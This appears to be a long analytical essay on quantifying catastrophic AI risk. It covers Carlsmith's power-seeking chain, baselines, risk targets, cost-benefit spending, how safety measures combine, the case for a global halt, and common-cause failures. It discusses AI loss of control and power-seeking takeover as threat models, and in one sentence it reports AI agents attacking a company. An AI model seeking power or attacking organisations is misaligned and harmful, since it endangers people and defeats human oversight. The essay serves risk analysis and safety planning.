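- 65% that some deployed systems then seek power in ways that do enormous damage
- 40% that this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power
- 95% that this loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential

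The product is about 5.1%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, which is the figure quoted by Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

Small disagreements multiply in a chain like this. If a sceptic lowers each of the first five probabilities by a quarter, the result is 1.2%, and if a pessimist raises each by a quarter, it is 15.7%. These results differ by a factor of almost 13, or 3.7 halvings, though neither person holds an extreme view about any one step. An estimate with fewer steps leaves less room for disagreements to multiply, but it also shows less of the reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over the next century, also quoted by Shulman and Thornley, multiplies only two probabilities, a 50% chance of human-level AI and a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe.

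Carlsmith's steps are also more useful than a single number because they show which step a measure would affect. For example, better alignment research should mainly lower the third probability. But his estimate covers only power-seeking AI, not misuse, so it cannot serve as the baseline for both pathways.

### What "no added measures" leaves out

A baseline includes only the measures that are already certain to happen. Most surveys instead ask respondents what they think will happen, so the answers also include whatever respondents expect companies and governments to do about the danger.

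Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a low probability that AI would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected warning events to trigger protective rules first. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An analyst who takes the panel's 5% as a baseline and then credits such restrictions as a new measure may therefore count the same reduction twice. The baseline without those restrictions is presumably higher than 5%, but nobody knows by how much.

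The study of 272 experts comes closest to what a wedge analysis needs. It compares a business-as-usual scenario, in which organizations and governments add no safeguards specific to AI, with one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". With those efforts, the average probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to about 12%, or 0.84 of a halving. The probability from competition between developers falls from 16.6% to about 7%, or roughly one and a quarter halvings. If these judgements are anywhere near right, pragmatic efforts would achieve only a small part of a hundredfold reduction. However, the study deliberately described those efforts only briefly, and it acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies.

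Business as usual is also hard to specify. Even if no one worried about catastrophe, companies would have commercial reasons to make their systems more reliable, but competition could also push them to drop existing safeguards. Public commitments complicate the baseline further. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. Under the strict definition, the baseline excludes a slowdown until it is certain to happen. An analyst can instead count it as a safety measure, but has to estimate the chance that it happens.

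### Limits on risk in other industries

Choosing a target is partly an ethical decision. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no level of existential risk is acceptable, because humanity cannot tolerate even one such failure. They recommend adding nines of reliability indefinitely, with each nine cutting the risk tenfold. If catastrophe is equally likely every year, each extra nine makes civilization last ten times longer on average, so they don't think the benefit of adding another nine falls steeply.

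That argument holds only if the danger lasts. If the risk is concentrated in a single decade, cutting it from 10% to 1% lowers the chance of catastrophe by 9 percentage points, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by only 0.9. Each further tenfold cut removes much less risk than the one before, so it makes sense to ask where to stop.

Other industries have had to set numerical limits on risk. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents, which is an added risk of about one in two million a year. If the same limit applied to an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, the target would be 0.0005% a decade. Reaching it from a baseline of 10% would take a 20,000-fold reduction, or 14.3 halvings. The nuclear goal protects individuals near a plant, so it doesn't account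 for how much worse it would be for everyone to die at once.

Aviation's limit comes from a calculation much like a wedge analysis. European certification guidance starts with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributes a tenth of these accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems. This gives a limit of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. The guidance then assumes that an airliner could fail catastrophically in about a hundred ways and divides the limit equally among them, which allows each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

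The unit makes this hard to transfer to AI. Under the combined limit, an aircraft that flew continuously for ten years would have a 0.9% chance of being lost to a system failure. That risk may be tolerable for one aircraft, but it would be a strange standard for the whole of humanity. Aviation regulators could also draw on a long record of accidents when they set their limit, and they can check it against new ones.

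AI rules have so far mostly avoided numerical limits on risk. Companies that sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to setting acceptance criteria for severe risks and explaining how they will decide whether a model meets them. The criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with a safety margin. A company might decide not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. But the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so two companies can comply with it while accepting quite different risks. Capability tiers are easier to test than probabilities, which is a good reason to use them, but an analyst still has to estimate how much risk remains below each tier.

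*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. It gives no figure for an acceptable probability, but almost any target one might propose is below 10%.

### Setting a target by costs and benefits

Another approach is to keep adding safety measures as long as the next one is worth its cost. The target is then the risk that remains when no further measure is worth adding.

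Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should apply the same cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes that they already use elsewhere. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%) into a total risk of about 17% over a century, assuming the three risks are independent. Spread evenly, this is 1.85% a decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

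AI accounts for a little over half of this. A constant risk that adds up to 10% over a century is 1.05% a decade, which implies about a 0.6% chance of death for each person. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the worst of the danger from AI may be more than a decade away, but they think a catastrophe is likely enough to justify much more spending even if governments place no value on future generations.

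In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. For comparison, he notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

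How much to spend also depends on how well the money works. In Jones's model, a one-time extinction risk δ falls as spending *x* rises:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending (with the population set to 1). His central case has a 1% risk over a decade, half of it removable, and spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share of output to spend falls to 8.3%. This share is at least 1% over most of the values he tries, but it can be zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

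With spending at 15.8%, the equation gives a fall in risk from 1% to about 0.67%, or 0.58 of a halving. Even unlimited spending could not get it below 0.5%. The cost-benefit approach therefore justifies both enormous spending and a very modest target, because Jones assumes that safety is expensive and that spending can remove at most half of the risk. His wide ranges for these assumptions make clear that they are guesses. Cheaper and more effective measures would justify a lower target, so an analyst who uses this approach must estimate what the measures can do before setting a final target.

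### A baseline that keeps rising

So far the baseline has been a single number for the whole period, but the yearly risk may grow as AI systems become more capable. Purely as an illustration, if the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, it reaches 51.2% in the tenth year, and the risk over the whole decade is 72%.

Now suppose that from the second year on, people add enough protection each year to halve the risk. This offsets the yearly doubling, so the yearly risk stays at 0.1% and the risk over the decade is about 1%. By the tenth year, they have put nine halvings in place, a 512-fold reduction, just to keep the risk level. To cut the yearly risk to a tenth of its starting level by then, they would need 12.3 halvings in total. If the risk doubled every two years instead, half a halving a year would hold it level.

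In such a world, starting three years late raises the risk over the decade from 1% to about 6%, even if people then add protection at the same pace. By the time they begin to hold the yearly risk level, it has already reached 0.8%.

Current forecasts suggest a yearly risk that stays roughly flat or falls, rather than one that doubles each year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave median forecasts of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Subtracting each median from the next gives a rough estimate of 0.07% a year until 2030, 0.09% a year until 2050 and 0.06% a year after that. The rapid-progress forecasts start at about 0.2% a year and later fall to about 0.1%.

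These forecasts, however, include the safeguards the experts expect. A flat forecast could mean they think the danger will stop growing, or that it will keep growing and protection will keep pace. In the second case, the baseline is still rising, and the forecast already includes much of the protection needed to keep the risk steady, though nobody has built it yet.

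## How the contributions combine

Once an analyst knows how many halvings of risk the target requires, they need to express the effect of each measure in halvings too. Percentage-point reductions in risk usually can't be added together the way tonnes of carbon can, because each measure can remove only the risk that the others have left.

### The size of a single measure

A measure covers part of the risk and leaves the rest alone. The uncovered part, 1 − coverage, stays as it was. Of the covered part, a share equal to 1 − effect remains. Adding these two remainders gives the multiplier, the number by which the measure multiplies the risk:

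multiplier = (1 − coverage) + coverage × (1 − effect) = 1 − (coverage × effect)

halvings = −log₂(multiplier)

A measure with an effect of 50% and a coverage of 60%, for example, has a multiplier of 0.7, or 0.51 of a halving.

| Share of the risk removed (coverage × effect) | Multiplier | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 3.32 |
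| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 |

Small measures contribute very little when risk reduction is counted in halvings. If each measure removes 10% of the remaining risk, cutting the risk tenfold takes 22 of them. Even a perfect measure supplies only 1.32 halvings at 60% coverage. Raising a perfect measure's coverage from 90% to 95% halves the remaining risk, just as raising it from zero to 50% does.

Many measures already have some coverage, and the baseline should include it. Suppose a safeguard with an effect of 50% goes from 40% coverage to 80%. Its multiplier falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the expansion multiplies the remaining risk by 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, which is 0.42 of a halving. Going from no coverage to 80% would be 0.74 of a halving, but crediting the expansion with that much would count existing protection as new.

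Public health researchers use the same arithmetic in the Lives Saved Tool, a model of deaths among mothers and children. As *Reducing diarrhoea deaths in South Africa* explains, the model multiplies each intervention's effectiveness by its coverage. An intervention that is 30% effective prevents 30% of the deaths from a given cause if it reaches everyone. The model applies each additional intervention to the deaths that remain.

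A forerunner of this tool served much the same purpose as a wedge analysis. *The role of modeling in evaluation of maternal and child health programs* describes how scientists in 2003 asked whether 23 existing interventions could meet the 2015 Millennium Development Goal for child mortality. They estimated that high coverage in the 42 countries that accounted for 90% of child deaths would cut child deaths there by over 60%, enough to meet the goal. But a 60% cut is only 1.32 halvings. If 23 well-supported interventions achieve little more than that, a plan that expects a hundredfold reduction from a handful of AI safety measures needs close scrutiny.

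### Several measures on one pathway

Suppose three measures act on loss of control and remove 30%, 50% and 75% of the risk. If they are independent, each removes the same percentage of whatever risk the others leave. The combined multiplier is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0875, so a risk of 6% falls to about 0.5%. Base-2 logarithms convert these multipliers into halvings of risk, which can be added in any order to give 0.51 + 1 + 2 = 3.51. Adding the percentages instead would give 155%, which is more than all of the risk. Measures that share a weakness provide fewer halvings than this sum, sometimes far fewer.

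Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the same multiplication to the stages of a disaster. Prevention can stop a catastrophe from happening, response can stop it from becoming global, and resilience can stop a global catastrophe from ending the human species. The probability of extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe happens, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. Halving any of the three halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which of them people can halve most often, and not which they can lower by the most percentage points.

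A probability close to 1 may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the damage is global almost at once, so *g* is near 1 and there is little anyone can do to lower it. The money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. In most other cases, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect the cheap improvements in any one layer to run out, so a large enough budget should cover all three layers.

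For catastrophic AI risk, only *c* and *g* matter, because mass death has already happened by the time resilience comes into play. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores interactions between layers. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow the research that would make the disease survivable.

### Measures on different pathways

Halvings on different pathways can't be added to get halvings of the total risk. Suppose misuse has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and loss of control has a 6% chance, for a total of about 10%. A measure that removes 90% of the loss-of-control risk achieves 3.32 halvings on that pathway. The total falls only to 4% + 0.6% = 4.6%, or by 1.12 halvings. A second, equally effective measure against loss of control would bring the total to 4.06%, and further measures on that pathway could not bring it below 4%.

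To account for this limit, the calculation has to multiply within each pathway first and then combine the pathways. The first measure multiplies the total risk by 0.46, so a calculation that used only the total would multiply it by 0.46² for two such measures, leaving 2.1%. The true figure is almost twice as high.

Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, gives a general formula for this. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that source *i* gets through its layer *j*, the total risk is

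*p* = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − ∏ⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ)

The inner product is the chance that every layer of protection against one source fails. One minus that is the chance of surviving that source, and the outer product is the chance of surviving all the sources, assuming they are independent.

For example, the 4% misuse risk could be the product of a 20% chance of a serious attempt and a 20% chance that the attempt causes a catastrophe. The 6% risk for loss of control could be split the same way, into 30% and 20%. The formula gives a total risk of 1 − (0.96 × 0.94), or 9.76%. This is slightly less than the sum of 10%, which double-counts the cases where both catastrophes happen. Halving either probability for loss of control lowers the total to 6.88%, while halving either one for misuse lowers it only to 7.88%.

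Working out the effect of a single halving helps with planning, though Howes was unsure whether it would lead to anything useful. If a halving takes the same effort on both pathways, the easiest way to get the total to 1% is to bring each pathway down to 0.5%. This takes 3 halvings for misuse and 3.58 for loss of control, or 6.58 in all, about twice the 3.32 calculated from the total alone. A measure that works on both pathways, as better security at AI companies partly does, counts toward both.

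When the risks are very large, even adding up percentage points gives the wrong answer. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) imagine that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 9% × 40% = 3.6% rather than 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

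Many people don't find this intuitive. In one experiment by Elga and colleagues, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent threats to minimise the chance that any of them happened. On average, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. But at the levels of risk in the misuse example, the benefit of favouring the greater threat almost disappears. If the chance of survival is 96% for misuse and 94% for loss of control, raising it by one percentage point adds 0.94 points to overall survival for misuse and 0.96 for loss of control, so simple addition is good enough.

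### What log-odds add

Howes also considers measuring risk in log-odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is nearly 1, so measuring in log-odds gives almost the same result as counting halvings. In base 2, halving a risk of 1% lowers the log-odds by 1.01, and halving a risk of 10% lowers them by 1.08.

Halvings and log-odds give different results when the risk is high. Going from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% to a target of 0.1% takes nearly ten halvings. The first reaches 50%, so it counts as about a tenth of the job, but in log-odds, getting to 50% is exactly half. The log-odds result seems closer to what a pessimist would say, since a person who thinks disaster is nearly certain presumably doubts that any ordinary measure could make survival an even bet. Log-odds are therefore a useful check against assuming that a measure can easily halve the risk when the baseline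 is very high.

Log-odds are less useful for adding up measures, because a measure that halves the risk counts for less as the risk falls. Halving a 90% risk lowers the log-odds by 3.46, but halving the resulting 45% lowers them by only about 1.5. Howes points out that no scale can treat catastrophe and survival symmetrically and also count every halving as one step. A symmetric scale puts a 50% risk at zero. Certain catastrophe is one halving above that, at 1, so certain survival must be at −1. But halving a 100% risk three times gives a 12.5% risk, which would be at −2, below certain survival.

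### The value of a halving at different levels of risk

A measure that halves the risk removes 5 percentage points if the risk is 10%, but only 0.5 points if other measures have already brought it down to 1%. The measure is then worth a tenth as much if the danger arises only once, but not necessarily if the danger recurs.

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) uses a model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* ÷ *r*, which includes the value of this century and the expected value of all later ones. Multiplying the two gives *fv*, because *r* cancels out. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth as much as halving a risk of 2%. A higher risk makes the measure more likely to prevent extinction this century,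 but it also lowers the expected value of the centuries that follow.

Howes considers a measure that permanently halves a yearly risk, *p*. The expected survival time is 1 ÷ *p* years, so halving *p* adds another 1 ÷ *p* years. Halving a lower risk therefore adds more years.

| Assumption | Value of halving a 10% risk | Value of halving a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| The danger comes once, then ends | 5% of the future's value | 0.5% of the future's value |
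| The danger returns every century, and the measure works for one century | Half a century's value | Half a century's value |
| The danger returns every year, and the measure works permanently | 10 more years | 100 more years |

The number of halvings needed to reach a target is the same under all three assumptions, but whether the last halving is worthwhile depends heavily on which assumption is true. The first assumption is the most natural if AI is dangerous mainly during a short transition, after which people know how to handle it. Thorstad considers a similar hypothesis, that existential risk in general is high now and will soon fall to a very low level, and argues that it is probably false.

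### Sharing the credit

Funders and governments often want to know how much of a reduction in risk is due to each measure. Suppose measure A removes 50% of a 10% risk and measure B, on the same pathway, removes 80%. Together they bring the risk down to 1%, a reduction of 9 percentage points. There are several ways to divide this reduction between them.

| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
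|---|---|---|---|
| First in | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Last in | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Shapley average | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| In proportion to halvings | 2.7 | 6.3 | 9 |

First-in credit is the amount of risk a measure would remove by itself. If the total risk is 10%, the first-in credits for A and B add up to 13 percentage points, which is more than the entire risk. Last-in credit is the amount a measure removes when the other is already in place. These credits add up to 4 points less than the 9 that A and B remove together. The Shapley average, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is the mean amount a measure removes over every possible order. A removes 5 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its average is 3. The averages for all the measures always sum to the total reduction.

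The best method depends on the decision. Someone considering cancelling A should use its last-in credit, since cancelling A would raise the risk by only 1 point. Someone who can adopt only one measure should compare the first-in figures. The Shapley average is suited to reporting who achieved what. For planning, it is better to count halvings of the risk, because A supplies 1 and B supplies 2.32 in any order.

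Another solution is to agree on an order in advance. According to *Estimating the child health equity potential of improved sanitation in Nepal*, the Lives Saved Tool applies prevention before treatment, so that nobody counts the same death twice. This makes the total correct, but treatments get less credit than they would if they came first.

When measures act on separate pathways, the percentage points each one removes don't depend on their order. If one measure removes 90% of the 4% risk from misuse and another removes 90% of the 6% risk from loss of control, they remove 3.6 and 5.4 points, whichever comes first. But the misuse measure cuts the total risk by 0.64 halvings if it comes first and by 2.2 if it comes second, because it then acts on most of the remaining risk. An analyst should therefore compare measures in halvings within a pathway and in percentage points between pathways.

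### When half a measure does almost nothing

These calculations all assume that a measure with half the coverage has half the effect on the risk. But some measures do very little until they pass a threshold. For instance, if attackers can switch to whichever AI company has no filter, most of the benefit may come only when the last company adds one. A commenter on *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking* compares this to a velociraptor enclosure, where raising the fence is useless until someone closes the gaps.

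The best way to divide money can change when a measure works only above a funding threshold. Suppose a foundation has $10 million, and every million it spends on ordinary measures removes 10% of the remaining risk. Spending all $10 million on ordinary measures lowers a 10% risk to 3.5%. Another programme achieves nothing with less than $8 million but removes 90% of the risk with that amount. Spending $8 million on this programme and $2 million on ordinary measures lowers the risk to 0.8%. Dividing the money evenly between the two leaves a risk of 5.9%, which is worse than either plan.

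Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that a large budget should cover every layer, because they assume that each additional dollar in a layer achieves less than the one before. Below a threshold, though, the next dollar may achieve more. If the foundation isn't sure that $8 million will be enough for the big programme to succeed, the concentrated plan gives a lower risk on average only if the chance of success is above about 63%.

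### Walls, bridges and acting at every point

Much of the disagreement about AI safety strategy concerns whether such thresholds exist. *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking* gives its author's work on standards for AI evaluations as an example of adding to a wall. Fields such as aviation have solid safety standards, so a mature AI safety field will presumably need them too, even if nobody can explain exactly how they would prevent a disaster. To someone who thinks the problem requires a bridge, such work may seem to have almost no value. Wall thinkers reply that bridge thinkers are neglecting useful but unglamorous work.

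One reply to the post argues that the two sides disagree more about how quickly effort reduces the risk than about how high the risk is. This seems right, since two people can both put the risk at 50% and still disagree about whether another year of ordinary research would change it. The wall view is correct if each additional unit of effort, starting today, removes a similar share of the remaining risk, while the bridge view is correct if the risk stays nearly flat until people do much more than they do now.

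Another reply divides the risk into the chance that people build superintelligence and the chance that it is misaligned if they do. If the second probability is close to 100% and nobody can lower it, the only useful work is lowering the first. The same reasoning led Cotton-Barratt and colleagues to give up on the response layer for large asteroids. But if careful developers can make misalignment much less likely, technical research deserves credit as well.

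Some people in AI safety want to act at every step on the way to disaster. Joseph Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities shows why this could work. Lowering one probability by a quarter is worth 0.42 of a halving of the total risk, while lowering five by a quarter each is worth about 2.1 halvings. The first quarter of a probability may also be much easier to remove than the last. For instance, if a dangerous project has several possible funders, it is easier to dissuade some of them than all of them.

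The argument depends on three conditions. First, the disaster must require every step, so that it can't bypass the ones people have made less likely. Second, even a modest effort at each step must make that step less likely, so there can't be a threshold below which effort achieves nothing. Third, the efforts must not all depend on the same thing. For example, if governments refuse to restrict AI because the danger doesn't feel real to them, researchers may well refuse to stop for the same reason.

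Climate policy suggests that the distinction between walls and bridges isn't always sharp. A commenter on *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking* notes that the Paris Agreement, a legally binding treaty, is as close to a bridge as climate policy has come, but that it hasn't solved climate change. The treaty also depended on thousands of small contributions, such as instruments for measuring gases in ice cores. The world could have managed without almost any one of these, but not without most of them. An analyst who assessed each contribution separately might give none of them any credit, and so be unable to explain how the treaty came about.

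### The case for a halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for a global halt to the development and deployment of the most advanced AI. The halt would last until researchers had robust solutions to the safety problems, possibly for decades.

Barnett and Scher argue that AI is likely to become far more capable than people within years or decades. Researchers can't reliably inspect or shape the goals of such systems, and learning how may take decades. Companies and countries racing each other won't wait that long. Winning the race wouldn't protect anyone, because a misaligned superintelligence would be just as deadly whether China or the United States built it. Barnett and Scher conclude that the world has to stop the race first and solve the technical problems afterwards.

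They accept that a halt doesn't have enough political support today. For now, they ask for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. This would include controls on specialised AI chips.

They compare the halt with three other courses. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide. Under a light touch, private companies carry on much as they do now. Under a threat of sabotage, rival countries hold each other back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead.

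| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Harmful lock-in means the world gets stuck with bad values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and nobody can convert "low" or "high" into halvings. But they do show how the pathways to catastrophe that a plan leaves open limit its effect. A national project might prevent misuse by keeping powerful AI away from terrorists, but it would still leave a high risk of losing control of the AI.

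Barnett and Scher list the assumptions that readers are most likely to dispute, and most of them affect how much measures other than a halt can achieve. They assume that alignment is too hard for research to supply many halvings in the time available, and that defences against threats such as biological weapons will often fall short. If either assumption is wrong, those measures can do more and a halt is less necessary. The halt also has to be politically possible, and governments have to be able to enforce it.

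An analyst can include that uncertainty by replacing coverage in the multiplier formula with the probability of a halt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a halt, which would remove 95% of a 10% risk. The multiplier is 1 − (0.2 × 0.95) = 0.81, which is 0.3 of a halving. The expected risk is 8.1%, a weighted average of 0.5% with a halt and 10% without one. Raising the chance of a halt from 20% to 30% would lower the average to about 7.2%. Even someone who thinks a partial treaty is useless can therefore value small efforts that make a full one more likely, provided that a full treaty already has a real chance.

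The off switch may also reduce risk directly, before anyone uses it. Barnett and Scher argue that the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI would be useful even to people who don't share their fear of misalignment, because it would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

They concede that a halt is not a complete strategy, because people would still have to decide how to develop AI afterwards. If the analysis covers ten years and the halt lasts nine, the halt may appear to remove most of the risk when it has only moved the danger to year eleven. It deserves full credit only if people use the time to make AI safer before they resume development.

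## How a common cause weakens several layers

Multiplying the effects of several measures gives their combined effect only if the measures fail independently. Engineers who design reactors, aircraft and chemical plants face the same problem with backup pumps and shutdown systems. They call a single condition that makes several layers fail together a common cause. It can be a flood, or a design mistake in every pump from the same factory. Even a rare common cause can account for most of the remaining risk, because it disables all the layers at once.

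### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to include a common cause in the calculation is the beta-factor model, which IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, suggests. Suppose each layer fails with probability *q*. The model assumes that a fraction β of these failures comes from a cause that disables every layer at once, and that the rest are independent. The shared cause then has a probability of β*q*, and each layer fails for reasons of its own with a probability of (1 − β)*q*. The chance that all *n* layers fail is approximately

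β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

If *q* and β are both 0.1, the shared cause has a 1% chance of occurring, and each layer has a 9% chance of failing by itself. Two layers fail together 0.01 + 0.09² = 1.81% of the time, and three fail together 1.07% of the time. If the layers were independent, the figures would be 1% and 0.1%.

| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | Independent | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 30% |
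|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 3.49% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 3.03% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% | 3.00% |
| Any number | Approaches 0 | At least 0.1% | At least 1% | At least 3% |

The first term, β*q*, is a floor, since adding layers shrinks only the second term. With β at 10%, the first layer supplies 3.32 halvings of risk, the second 2.47, the third 0.75 and the fourth 0.09. All further layers combined would supply about 0.01.

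Tests on two layers may not reveal how much a shared cause weakens a larger set. If one layer has failed, a second fails 18% of the time instead of 10%, which may look tolerable. But once two have failed, the shared cause is the most likely explanation, so a third fails 59% of the time.

Improving each layer doesn't necessarily lower the floor on the chance that all the layers fail together. Suppose that careful maintenance cuts each layer's own failures from 9% to 1% but leaves the shared cause at 1%. Each layer now fails about 2% of the time instead of 10%, but three layers still fail together about 1% of the time. Meanwhile β, the share of a layer's failures that come from the shared cause, has risen from 10% to 50%, so an analyst can't assume that β will stay the same when the layers improve.

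Assuming independence also becomes more dangerous as layers get more reliable. If two independent layers each fail once in a thousand times, they fail together once in a million times. If just 1% of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, the layers fail together about eleven times as often.

### Gaps that several measures share

Measures can also share a gap in coverage. For example, three AI safeguards might each work only at companies that agree to adopt them. A company that refused would escape all three, even if none of them malfunctioned.

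Suppose that each of three measures covers 90% of the risk and removes 90% of what it covers. Each one leaves 19% of the risk, by the multiplier formula. If their gaps are independent, together they leave 0.19³, or 0.69%, which is a 146-fold reduction. But if all three miss the same 10% of the risk, they leave

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.1009

This is only a 9.9-fold reduction, or 3.3 halvings instead of 7.2. A single measure with the same gap but no other failures would do slightly better than all three, with a tenfold reduction. If only half of each gap is shared and the rest is independent, the reduction is about 19-fold, so sharing half the gap causes most of the loss that sharing all of it would.

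A measure that covers part of the shared gap can reduce total risk more than a much more effective measure that leaves the gap open. If a fourth measure covers only half of the gap and removes 90% of the risk there, the total reduction rises from 9.9-fold to about 18-fold. A fourth measure with the same gap as the others could not raise it above tenfold, however effective it was elsewhere.

Planners can also do better than they would with independent gaps by arranging the three measures so that no two gaps overlap. Each part of the risk then has at least two measures covering it, and the remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.1³, or 0.37%, which is a 270-fold reduction. The total reduction therefore depends on which 90% of the risk each measure covers, which the coverage figures alone don't show.

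### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Independence is especially hard to achieve in software, because copies of a program contain the same mistakes. N-version programming tries to avoid this by having separate programmers write several versions from the same specification. The versions run in parallel, and the system accepts the answer that most of them give. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Its supporters assumed that people who worked separately would make different mistakes. Some argued that each version would then not need to be as reliable, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

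*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson in 1986, tested this assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and each got a different set so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and checked the results against a thoroughly tested reference program.

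The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed in more than one case in a thousand. However, two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. One Irvine program failed in fewer than one in a thousand cases overall, but it failed in all 323 cases where one Virginia program failed.

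Many of the mistakes were subtle. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot about 180°. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. The common faults they had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teachers don't explain them.

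Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Another possibility is that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. In that case, more testing would make each program more reliable but also raise β, as maintenance did in the example above.

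The published counts also let us check how well the beta-factor model fits. The table averages over every possible set of one, two or three of the 27 programs.

| Programs that all fail in the same case | Observed, per million cases | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

Adding a second program makes a complete failure about 54 times rarer, which is valuable but far less than the 1,900-fold improvement expected if the programs failed independently. The ratio of 13 to 702 gives a β of slightly under 2%. A third program makes complete failure another twelve times rarer, although the basic model with that β predicts almost no further benefit. The model underestimates the benefit because the shared mistakes usually affected several programs but not all. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, covers several alternatives,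 including a multiple beta-factor model, which allows a cause to disable only some of the layers. Such models are more realistic but need more data.

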